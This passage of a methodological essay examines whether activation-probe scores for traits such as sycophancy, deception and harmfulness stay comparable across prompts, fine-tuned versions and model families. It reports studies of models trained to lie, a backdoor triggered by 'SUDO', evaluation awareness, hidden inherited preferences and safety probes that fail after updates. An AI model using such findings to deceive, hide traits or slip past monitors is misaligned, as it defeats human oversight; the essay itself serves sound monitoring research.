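The dataset that set the cut-off has the same weakness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that the dataset's tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its examples of real use are users' requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUC of 0.993. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly backwards. Nguyen and colleagues had found that prompt length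 (0.584) and special characters (0.598) did worse than their direction (0.816), but that rules out only those two cues. The 100% for insider trading could come from evaluation awareness, from layout or from both.

The language of a prompt may also add a constant to its score. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) cites two studies of refusal. Wang and others found that refusal directions are roughly parallel in 14 languages, while the other study found only a weak trace of the English refusal signal in four African languages. Even perfectly parallel directions would not make scores comparable across languages, because all the activations in one language could still lie further along the shared direction than those in another.

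### The gambling study

If a prompt's topic affects both the score and the model's behaviour, the two will be correlated even when neither influences the other. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found such a case while studying the realisation effect from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in a share they still own, and less after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled or still open, and used 756 pairs to fit a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They also gave the model 648 prompts about casinos and investments, each asking for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

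Across these prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84.44 francs larger (p < 0.00001). The difference fell to 5.21 francs (p = 0.776), well within what chance would produce, after controlling for the topic, the size of the outcome, whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, the source of the prompt and whether the prompt was the settled or the open member of its pair. With the same controls, the estimate for the risk level barely changed, from 0.136 to 0.134 points, but it was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.053).

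Differences in topic between prompts can produce a correlation between score and behavior. Suppose two casino prompts score 10 and 12 and the model bets 300 francs on both, while two investment prompts score 2 and 4 and the model bets 100 francs on both. Higher scores go with larger bets across all four prompts, but within each topic the bet stays the same when the score changes.

Walsh and Barkett ran a stricter test on matched pairs of prompts. For each pair, they subtracted the open version's projection from the settled version's, did the same with the two wagers, and checked whether pairs with larger gaps in projection also had larger gaps in wager. The subtraction removed whatever the two prompts had in common, such as the topic. The correlation was 0.072, so the gap in projection accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in the gap in wagers. For the risk level, the correlation was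 0.001.

This test would miss an effect that was the same in every pair. If settling a loss always cut the wager by 50 francs, the difference in wager would be the same in every pair, and the test would find no correlation. The regression has a similar limitation because it controlled for the contrast between settled and open. The steering results partly address this limitation. Steering towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but steering towards "open" also raised it, by 12 francs, and the median change was always zero. The projection tracks whether an outcome is settled, but these results don't support using it as a measure of the model's appetite for risk.

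### Prompts that change how strongly a trait registers

A prompt can also change the loading. The three replies with 1, 2 and 3 units of sycophancy could score 2, 4 and 6 in chat but 1, 2 and 3 in a discussion of a contract. The most sycophantic reply about the contract would then score lower than the middle chat reply. This is non-uniform DIF, and subtracting a constant cannot correct it.

In Walsh and Barkett's data, the settled version scored an average of 413 points higher than the open version in new pairs written like the ones used for fitting. In pairs that asked the model to decide on a wager or an investment, the change from open to settled raised the score by only 137 points, about a third as much. A smaller set of pairs written by another model gave similar gaps of 444 and 123 points. The decision prompts covered only casinos and finance, so the smaller gap may come from the topic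 as well as from the request for a decision.

Loadings can change because the geometry of the activations changes. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the difference between a model's activations for a true and a false answer about the same statement, with and without a passage of background text, in four models on eight datasets. In the final layer, the passage multiplied the length of this difference by between 0.85 and 1.34 on average. It also rotated the difference. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle layers, but never zero.

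For a direction fitted without the passage and then kept fixed, both changes matter:

new gap in scores / old gap = (new length / old length) × cos θ

If a passage in the prompt makes the difference between the activations for true and false answers 1.2 times as long, and turns it from the scoring direction to 60 degrees away, the gap in scores falls to 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of its old value, even though the activations are further apart. The angle depends on what the passage contains. In Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the difference 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did.

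System prompts can change a model's behaviour while barely changing its score. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for three components of empathy in three small models, then gave the models personas such as "You are a cynical person." A classifier rated the replies from 0 to 2 for emotional acknowledgement. The cynical persona lowered this rating by up to 0.74 compared with the plain prompt "You are a person," but no persona changed the projection (a cosine) by more than 0.055. In two of the models, steering along the direction moved the rating and the projection together.

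The three empathy directions together captured only about 3% of the squared length of the average change in activations that a persona caused. Three random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would capture less than 0.1% on average, so 3% is more than chance, but it leaves out most of the change. Someone who compared system prompts by projection alone could easily miss a large fall in empathy.

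### Prompts that reverse the sign

In the extreme case, the loading is negative. With an intercept of 8 and a loading of −2, replies with 1, 2 and 3 units of sycophancy score 6, 4 and 2. The ranking is reversed, but the average is still 4, as in ordinary chat, so comparing averages would show no difference.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B to correct and incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then added a short exchange before new questions, in which the user declared "opposite day" and the model gave two inverted answers. After this exchange, incorrect answers scored higher than correct ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

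The direction may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the facts. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, then replayed a conversation in which an AI system discusses its own consciousness. Scores for basic science questions hardly changed, but scores for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed. The right answer to that question is disputed, but the same thing happened with a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, where the right answers are clearer. A researcher measuring drift in a long conversation could therefore miss a reversal on the topic under discussion if they checked the direction only on general knowledge.

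*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to isolate the cause of one such reversal. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. The true value and the required answer are therefore always the same with allies, so a direction fitted only to ally trials could track either.

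Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A truth direction fitted to ally trials then had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, so its scores ranked the true values almost perfectly in reverse. A direction fitted to trials of both kinds had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true value. The second direction was fitted to about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, which someone monitoring a deceptive model may not have.

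Fitting a direction only to ally trials does not always lead to a reversal. With this method, the AUC was 0.815 for a Llama model and 0.969 for a Mistral model, both of which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value.

### The prompts used to fit the direction

Prompts also affect scores earlier, when researchers fit the direction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception classifiers on Gemma 2 9B. Each classifier learned to tell whether the model's system prompt called for honesty or deception, using the same factual statements as replies under both prompts. The researchers varied the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens they averaged over. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training facts and 0.6% for the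 choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, system prompts explained 71.0%.

These percentages measure how well different classifiers perform on the same evaluation data. They do not mean that 70.6% of the variation in deception scores comes from the prompts for the scored replies.

The best pair of prompts depended on the kind of lie. On one set from MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure, the standard pair ("Pretend you are an honest person" or "a deceptive person") had an AUC of 0.374, so honest replies tended to score as more deceptive than lies. A pair about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company. The standard classifier flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while one trained on overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard classifier may treat the truth as deceptive when the role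 calls for a lie. This resembles Jayabahu's case, where a direction could follow the required answer instead of the truth.

To show 16 classifiers on one chart, Natarajan and colleagues subtracted from each classifier's scores its median score on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. This gives the classifiers a common zero but leaves the order of the replies unchanged, so an AUC of 0.374 stays at 0.374. It also doesn't equalise loadings, and it cannot remove the points that a role-play prompt adds, because ordinary instructions rarely involve role-play.

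In Noël's experiment, changing only the wording of the contrast greatly changed the resulting direction. The experiment combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of presenting ordinary use, wrapped around identical tasks. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

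Larger models seemed more aware of being tested under some wordings and less aware under others. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Four models are very few, but each wording gave much the same trend when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test items, so noise in the items doesn't explain the range. Averaging over more wordings would therefore help far more than adding items. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would reach the conventional standard of reliability if models differ as much as published scores suggest, but no number would be enough for differences as small as those among these four models.

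Refitting the direction for every prompt adds this variation to the comparison. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of a system prompt telling it to deceive rivals. AUC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 with a direction refitted for each version, and from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single direction fitted on a separate reference prompt. For one version, the refitted direction scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. Jayabahu therefore advises researchers to score every condition with one fixed direction and report the results beside those from the refitted directions, because otherwise they can't tell a change in the activations from a change in the direction.

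A frozen direction can also fail. When Jayabahu transferred directions to a task in which the model had to work out the secret value, AUC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted directions reached 1.000. Even a high AUC under every prompt doesn't show that a score of 7 always means the same thing, because AUC is calculated within one prompt and isn't affected by any constant the prompt adds. The frozen classifier's accuracy on ally trials depends on a fixed cut-off, and it varied from 79% to 100% across the 14 versions. Shifts in that constant could explain the variation.

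### What the remedies restore

Fitting a direction on matched pairs keeps topic and length out of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, which differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. Its authors think the direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features. But in Noël's results, the wording determined most of the direction even though the tasks were identical. A researcher can use matched pairs to rule out topic as the explanation for a difference in scores, but needs several wordings to rule out the phrasing of the contrast.

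Comparing the scores of two replies to the same prompt cancels the intercept, as subtracting a baseline does. If the loading is positive and the errors are small, the difference shows which reply has more of the trait. Comparing the sizes of these differences across prompts requires metric invariance. In Walsh and Barkett's data, the same change from open to settled would change the score three times as much in one kind of prompt as in the other.

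A neutral control extends this to score levels, provided that it shares the prompt's topic and format. For medical conversations, a plain medical reply meets this condition, but the Alpaca median does not. Comparison with a suitable control supports claims such as "more sycophantic than a plain reply in this context". Researchers can also use controls for directions. Noël randomly flipped the labels used to fit directions, which removed any information about testing from the labels. The resulting directions still achieved 70 to 116% of the published directions' above-chance separation on the dataset. Without such a control, a researcher might credit the trait with a separation that a meaningless direction can achieve.

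Scores for two fixed replies under each prompt can also replace pole scores in correcting for the loading. Suppose a plain reply and a flattering one score 2 and 8 in chat but 5 and 8 in a medical conversation. A medical reply that scores 7 is two-thirds of the way from the plain reply to the flattering one, so it corresponds to a chat score of 6. This assumes that each fixed reply is as sycophantic in the medical conversation as it is in chat, which may not be true, since praise that is harmless for a poem could be seriously sycophantic when a patient proposes to stop treatment. Formal tests for DIF use more indicators to check such assumptions.

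Fitting the direction on mixed contexts can keep the context from affecting the score. In the example with a test direction and a format direction, suppose half the tests and half the users' messages are in benchmark format. The difference between the means is then (3, 0) instead of (3, 4), so format no longer affects the score. When Devbunova trained the classifier on both formats, the share of rewritten messages that it labelled as tests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and it still labelled all the conversational test items as tests. However, the training and test examples came from the same four sets, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the sets.

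Fitting a direction on a mix of contexts restores comparisons across those contexts if their loadings are also equal, but it guarantees nothing about other contexts. Lampinen and colleagues' refitted direction worked in opposite day but still reversed in the conversation about consciousness. The directions that fell to 0.282 in Jayabahu's new task had also been fitted on a mix, in that case of ally and rival trials.

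## Can a model be compared with its own fine-tuned versions?

Two versions of one model are easier to compare than two unrelated models. Fine-tuning adjusts the original model's weights, so both versions have the same layers, the same number of entries in each activation and usually the same tokens. A researcher can fit a sycophancy direction in the original and project the fine-tuned model's activations onto it. In an unrelated model, the 500th entry of an activation doesn't correspond to the original's 500th entry.

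How much fine-tuning changes a model's activations depends on the type of training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models, which have only learned to continue text, with models trained from them. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the activations, whose cosine similarity with the base model's on the same prompts was at least 0.9998. In distilled models, which learn from reasoning written by a stronger model, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96.

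Tsatsos also fitted linear probes for harmful requests. Each probe scores a prompt by its projection onto a fitted direction, plus a constant. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts in the distilled and chat successors differed from the base model's by 17 to 35 degrees, but the base model's probes separated the two kinds of prompt about as well in the successors as in the base model, with changes in AUC between −0.011 and +0.027.

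### Frozen and refitted directions

A researcher can use the original model's direction for both versions or refit the direction in each. As in comparisons between prompts, using the same direction means that any change in the score must come from the activations. But the activations may change because the fine-tuned model has more of the trait or because it encodes the same amount differently.

Refitting the direction on each fine-tuned version captures how that version encodes the trait, but the scores are then measured along different directions. In the persona-vector method, the model writes the examples used to fit its direction, so a version that flatters more extravagantly would also produce more extravagant examples. Each refit adds sampling error as well.

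Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well frozen probes work after updates to two models. The probes were fitted to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. After fine-tuning with small add-on weights, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, it fell that much in only 1 to 3% of cases. Refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases that Duan checked, so most of the information was still present along a different direction.

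Updating a model affects some directions more than others. Across all updates, the personal-information probes had large drops in 57% of cases and the refusal probes in 8%. If a fine-tuned model's score falls on one trait and holds steady on another, the difference may therefore come from the directions. Duan also reports much larger losses than Tsatsos, but the reason is unclear because the studies differ in their models, prompts, training and choice of tokens.

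### How a score can rise when the trait has not changed

Suppose that fine-tuning changes the activation for a given text from h to Ah + b. The matrix A stretches, turns or mixes the entries, and b adds the same shift to every activation. A frozen direction v of length one then gives

v · (Ah + b) = v · Ah + v · b

To connect this to the measurement model, write the original activation as h₀ + ξt, leaving out noise. Here h₀ is the activation when the trait is at zero, and t is the movement that one unit of the trait produces. The two scores are

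original: s = v · h₀ + (v · t)ξ

fine-tuned: s′ = (v · Ah₀ + v · b) + (v · At)ξ′

The intercept has changed from α = v · h₀ to α′ = v · Ah₀ + v · b, and the loading from λ = v · t to λ′ = v · At. Subtracting the original score gives

s′ − s = (α′ − α) + (λ′ − λ)ξ + λ′(ξ′ − ξ)

Only the last term is a change in the trait.

In a two-dimensional example, the first entry tracks sycophancy and the second tracks formality. A reply with ξ units of sycophancy has the activation (2ξ, 5), and v is (1, 0), so the score is 2ξ. Let A have the rows (1.5, 0.4) and (0, 1), and let b be (1, 0). The new score is

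1.5 × 2ξ + 0.4 × 5 + 1 = 3ξ + 3

A reply with 2 units of sycophancy now scores 9 instead of 4. Of the five extra points, three come from the higher intercept and two from the higher loading. Two of the intercept's three points come from formality that A has mixed into the first entry. The reply itself can stay the same if the later layers have adapted to the larger values. In the original model, a score of 9 would have meant 4.5 units of sycophancy.

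Shire and Kim (2026) observed such shifts in public models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Their probes score how harmful a prompt is, and they gave both versions of each model the same prompts, so the harmfulness could not have changed. They set a cut-off that flagged about 1% of harmless prompts in the original, then used the same probe and cut-off on the updated version. The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

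Across 18 comparisons, no AUC changed by more than 0.006, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In that one, the probe's detection rate for harmful prompts also dropped, from 74% to 37%. A frozen direction can therefore still rank texts correctly within each version when its scores are no longer comparable between versions.

Subtracting a constant would not have corrected most of these shifts. Shire and Kim took 120 combinations of model, dataset and layer in which the false-alarm rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5. Shifting the original scores by the change in their mean reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in only 32 of the 120 combinations. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well raised that to 103. The spread includes noise, so it is only a rough guide to the loading.

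The step from a base model to a chat model seems the riskiest. In OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints, false alarms rose about sixfold at the first stage of chat training and by only 5 to 6% at each of the next two. The input format also changed at the first stage, which may explain part of the rise. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) likewise found that probe accuracy changed most at that stage, rising from 0.787 to 0.953 and then levelling off.

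### Separating drift from a change in the trait

Scores on neutral prompts can serve as a baseline for each version. In the example, a reply with no sycophancy scores 0 before fine-tuning and 3 afterwards, so subtracting the baselines turns scores of 4 and 9 into 4 and 6. As with any baseline, this doesn't correct the loading, and it works only if both baselines contain the same amount of the trait. If fine-tuning has taught the model to flatter everyone, even in reply to neutral prompts, the subtraction also removes the change that the researcher wants to measure.

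Nghiem and colleagues assume the opposite and treat drift on neutral prompts as the warning sign. Harmless fine-tuning can also cause this drift. Two of their Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The pattern across all seven trait directions distinguished them.

Running the same two finished replies through both versions also corrects for the loading, as it did between prompts, and the score no longer depends on what the model writes. In the example, a frank reply with no sycophancy scores 0 in the original version and 3 in the fine-tuned one. A flattering reply with 2 units of sycophancy scores 4 and 9. These scores are enough to convert any other score from the fine-tuned version to the original's scale. The conversion assumes that reading a flattering reply affects the activations in the same way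 as writing one, and that the model's own sycophancy does not affect how it processes the replies it reads.

Researchers can use control directions unrelated to the trait to measure how far directions have moved in general. Tsatsos built 38 of them from labels that had nothing to do with safety, and distillation rotated them about as far as the safety direction, so the rotation is not evidence that distillation affected safety in particular. Controls work best when researchers build them the same way as the trait direction. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012 with any given shift, and a fitted direction may exceed that for reasons unrelated to the trait.

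A small cosine can still matter if the shift is long. Shire and Kim found that 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data moved Mistral's average activation for harmless prompts 51 units, with a cosine of 0.041 with the harm direction. The average therefore moved about 2.1 units along that direction. Fine-tuning on general instructions moved it 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, which is almost no movement along the direction.

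Refitting the direction shows whether it has turned. In the example, the difference between the flattering and the frank reply changes from (4, 0) to (6, 0), so the refitted direction is identical to the frozen one, although both the intercept and the loading have changed. The length of the unscaled difference grows by half, which shows the change in loading, provided the examples contain the same amount of the trait in both versions.

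### A preference passed down through ten generations

Vo and colleagues used a frozen direction to track a preference for owls through a series of fine-tuned models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher, on 90 examples that favoured owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies made up of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those. This student then produced the numbers for the next student, and so on for ten generations. They ran three such lineages, in which only the teachers were trained on text about owls.

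To find the direction, the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the teachers' on 20 prompts about choosing an animal. They scored each lineage on a direction built from the other two teachers, so that no lineage helped define the direction used to score it. The projection measures how far a student has moved from the original model. They also counted how many replies to 20 other prompts mentioned an owl.

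Every reply from the teachers did, compared with 56% in the first generation of students, 21% in the tenth and none of the original model's 300 replies. The projection faded more slowly. At layer 24, the tenth generation still had 58% of the teachers' projection. These results come from tests with Qwen's default system prompt, which was also in place during training. Other system prompts changed the tenth generation's results:

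| System prompt | Replies mentioning an owl | Projection, relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 38 of 180 | 100% |
| "You are ChatGPT, a helpful assistant made by OpenAI." | 3 of 180 | 67% |
| Empty | 0 of 180 | 30% |

With the empty prompt, the students never mentioned owls, but their projections were positive on all 20 test prompts. The teachers mentioned owls in 75 to 87% of replies with the same prompt, so the word count could still detect the preference. Vo and colleagues conclude that a trait can be present internally without showing in behaviour.

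The controls support this only in part. The silent students had projections of 26 to 31, while students of a teacher with no owl training stayed between −0.95 and +0.13. In another lineage, the teacher produced too little usable data to pass on the preference. The tenth generation of that lineage scored about zero with the empty prompt, as expected, but 25 with the default prompt, almost as high as the silent students. A projection of that size can therefore occur without an inherited preference.

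The tenth generation scored 11.8 to 14.3 on a direction contrasting owls with dolphins, but it also scored 11.7 to 12.2 on a decoy direction built by contrasting one set of dolphin prompts with another. A positive score on the owl–dolphin direction is therefore not evidence of a preference for owls.

Steering provides better evidence that the students inherited something specific. When the researchers added the tenth generation's average displacement to the original model, it mentioned owls in 21% of replies with the default prompt and 19% with the empty one. Displacements from the two control lineages never had this effect at the same strengths. But the researchers measured the students' displacement with the default prompt, so the experiment shows only that the students carry the preference with that prompt. It doesn't show that their weaker activations with the empty prompt would be enough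 to produce the preference, and the trait may be silent simply because it is weak.

Ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can also make a model's answers a worse guide to what its activations encode. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock then swapped activations between checkpoints of two models to locate the change. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change, but swapping those at the tokens of the text itself did not. Scores taken over a text may therefore be easier to compare between versions than scores taken at the last token of the prompt.

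### A trigger inside one fine-tuned model

Comparing a fine-tuned model with itself avoids the problem of A and b, because the weights stay the same. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave maliciously only when a trigger such as "SUDO" preceded the user's message, using 500 examples with the trigger and 500 without it. They projected the activations of Qwen2.5-14B's replies onto an "evil" persona vector, and a judge model rated the replies for evil from 0 to 100.

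The projections and the ratings both stayed near their baselines without the trigger and rose sharply with it, and larger projections went with higher ratings. Projections onto the same vector were also high for successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that suited the malicious character, but they were near baseline for direct harmful requests that failed.

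This supports using the projection to detect when the character is active. It is weaker evidence that the projection measures how evil a reply is, because replies with and without the trigger form two very different groups. As with the casino and investment prompts, the two measures could be strongly related overall but unrelated within each group. The projections also come from the replies, so they may partly reflect the malicious text already written.

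Su and colleagues also compared fine-tuned versions and found that training on evil replies moved activations further along the vector than training on incorrect advice did. The model trained on evil replies also behaved in a more evil way. Because the versions have different weights, part of the shift could come from a new intercept or loading.

### Probes that are unaffected by affine changes

A change of the form Ah + b is called affine. If A is known and has an inverse, a researcher can adjust the direction to undo the change:

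v′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀv

v′ · (Ah + b) = v · h + v′ · b

In the two-dimensional example, v′ is about (0.67, −0.27). The fine-tuned activation (9, 5) has a projection of 4.67 onto v′, and subtracting v′ · b (0.67) restores the original score of 4. v′ has to keep its own length, because scaling it to length one would change the loading again. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Among simple probes, only families of polynomials up to a fixed degree are closed under every affine change. These include linear probes, so for any linear probe in the original coordinates, some linear probe in the new coordinates gives the same scores.

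In practice, researchers have to estimate the map. Duan did so by running the same unlabelled prompts through both versions. For all 111 stale probes tested, this recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map. AUC held up, but the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with one kind of map and in 13 of 27 with the other. An estimated map can evidently be accurate enough for ranking texts but not for comparing levels.

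Leask and Al Moubayed write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations instead of tying it to fixed coordinates. This preserves the probe's performance and makes it unaffected by affine changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses landmark prompts for a similar purpose. Ordinary probes in Qwen2.5-3B lost 8 to 10 points of AUC (out of 100) after the model was trained on refusals. Probes based on one global set of landmarks lost much less, but a local version that helped in the 3B model made results worse in the 7B model.

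Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations explain part of the poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models in some cases, and that the underlying structure changes less than other methods suggest. So when a frozen probe fails after fine-tuning, the model may still represent the trait much as it did before.

These probes cannot always show whether the trait has increased. If fine-tuning makes every reply two units more sycophantic, it adds 2t to every activation, which is an affine change. A probe unaffected by all affine changes would give the same scores as before. To detect the increase, researchers would have to estimate A and b from texts in which they know the trait has stayed the same.

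## Can models from different families be compared?

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so a direction fitted in one often still works in the other. Models from different families, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, start from unrelated random weights and learn from different data. Their activations may also differ in length. Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096 entries, while those of Microsoft's Phi-4 have 5,120. Even when the lengths match, as with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at 3,584 entries each, projecting Gemma's activations onto a Qwen direction would give a meaningless result. Researchers therefore fit a separate direction in each model, but the scores still have no common unit.

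### Why raw scores have no common unit

Most current models normalise an activation before each block reads it, which includes dividing the activation by its length. If N is this step and f₁, f₂ and so on are the blocks, then

h₁ = h₀ + f₁(N(h₀)), h₂ = h₁ + f₂(N(h₁)), …

Now multiply the input embedding and every block's output by a positive constant c. Because N divides by length, N(ch₀) = N(h₀), so

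h₁′ = ch₀ + c f₁(N(ch₀)) = c(h₀ + f₁(N(h₀))) = ch₁

The same reasoning applies at every later layer, and the final normalisation removes c before the model predicts the next token. The outputs stay the same, apart from a negligible effect of the small number that N adds to avoid dividing by zero. (In models that reuse the input embedding to produce the output, the gains in the final normalisation must also shrink by c.) The means of the two groups of example texts grow by c as well, so refitting gives the same trait direction d, and

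s′ = ch · d = cs

With c = 10, a reply that scored 7 scores 70, although the model has written the same words. The intercept and the loading are also ten times larger. We can't infer c from the model's behaviour, so a higher raw score in one model than in another may reflect only the scale of its activations.

Rotations cause a different problem. Suppose the same rotation Q is applied to everything a model writes to the residual stream, and every block undoes the rotation before using its input. Rotation preserves length, so normalisation still works once its gains for individual entries have been moved into the weights that follow. A quarter turn takes the activation (3, 4) to (−4, 3). The old direction (1, 0) would then give a score of −4 instead of 3, but refitting gives the direction (0, 1) and restores the 3. In general, (Qh) · (Qd) = h · d. Some compression methods rotate activations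 in this way to spread out extreme values, as Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) mention in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. Refitting the direction in each model therefore corrects for a rotation, but not for c.

Activation scale differs a great deal between models. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured average activation length halfway through four models of similar size. The last column gives the projection score an average-length activation would have if its cosine with the trait direction were 0.1.

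| Model | Average length | Score at a cosine of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 26.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 40.3 |

A single conversion factor would not fix this, because the ratio of activation lengths between two models also changes with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares GPT-J and Pythia, two older open models, with a Llama model at five layers. Activations were between 4.8 and 20.1 times longer in the older models, depending on the layer. Over those layers, average length grew by a factor of 8.8 in Llama, 3.1 in GPT-J and 3.7 in Pythia.

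Size does not explain the differences either. Chen, Tian and colleagues recorded the largest single entry in the activations of each of 27 models and checkpoints. It was 167 in Qwen3.5-27B and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B, which have about the same number of weights. The training recipe probably matters more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) found similar first-layer lengths across three generations of OLMo models but large differences between families. The way a researcher loads a model may matter too. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that length increased from about 50 to about 430 in a Qwen model and attributes the increase to storing the model's weights in four bits.

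### Does dividing by activation length help?

Dividing a score by the model's average activation length removes c exactly, because cs/cL = s/L. Many steering studies also express steering strength as a fraction of activation length. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a given fraction means the same thing at every layer and in every model.

Some evidence supports this. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a steering strength of 2 in Llama had the same qualitative effects as a strength of 60 in Qwen, and both were about the same fraction of their model's activation length. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how raw units can mislead. They steered 17 models from five families towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much more likely each model became to mention the concept. With a fixed raw strength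 and layer, the effect grew steadily with model size across the Qwen3 models they compared, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, as if larger models were easier to steer. But the same raw strength ranged from 12% to 27% of activation length, with no clear relation to model size.

Correcting the unit, the measure of the effect, or the use of one layer and strength for every model was alone enough to remove the apparent trend. When the researchers expressed strength relative to length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The data don't establish a trend, though a moderate one is still possible.

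Removing c still does not make the units equal. One unit of sycophancy might move the activation by 5% of its length in one model and by 10% in another, and the second model would then have twice the corrected loading. Wu and colleagues' results for larger models are consistent with such differences, with an effect of 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B and between 4.5 and 7.1 in four Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each model, and they did not use the figures to rank models.

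It makes little difference whether researchers divide by the average length or by each activation's own length, as cosine similarity does. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, at the last token of question-and-answer pairs, the standard deviation of length after the first three layers was at most 8.5% of the mean in the study's four main models and 14.6% across all eight. The choice of tokens to include in the average matters more, because the very long first-token activations that Gahtan and colleagues measured can dominate it.

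### The Assistant Axis in three families

Researchers can avoid the problem of different coordinates by comparing how models arrange the same set of cases. *The Assistant Axis* does this with 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the researchers combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. A judge model then labelled each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers excluded the last group and averaged middle-layer activations over the tokens of the remaining replies to get a vector for each role. Roles with enough full and partial performances had two vectors, one for each type.

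The researchers subtracted the average of all the role vectors and used principal component analysis to find the directions, or components, along which the vectors varied most. Four components captured 70% of the variation in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. For each component, the researchers then computed its cosine similarity with every role vector. They call these similarities role loadings, although they are not loadings in the sense of the measurement model. Because each similarity is labelled by role, two models' lists of similarities can be correlated even if their activations have different numbers of entries.

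| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to zero |

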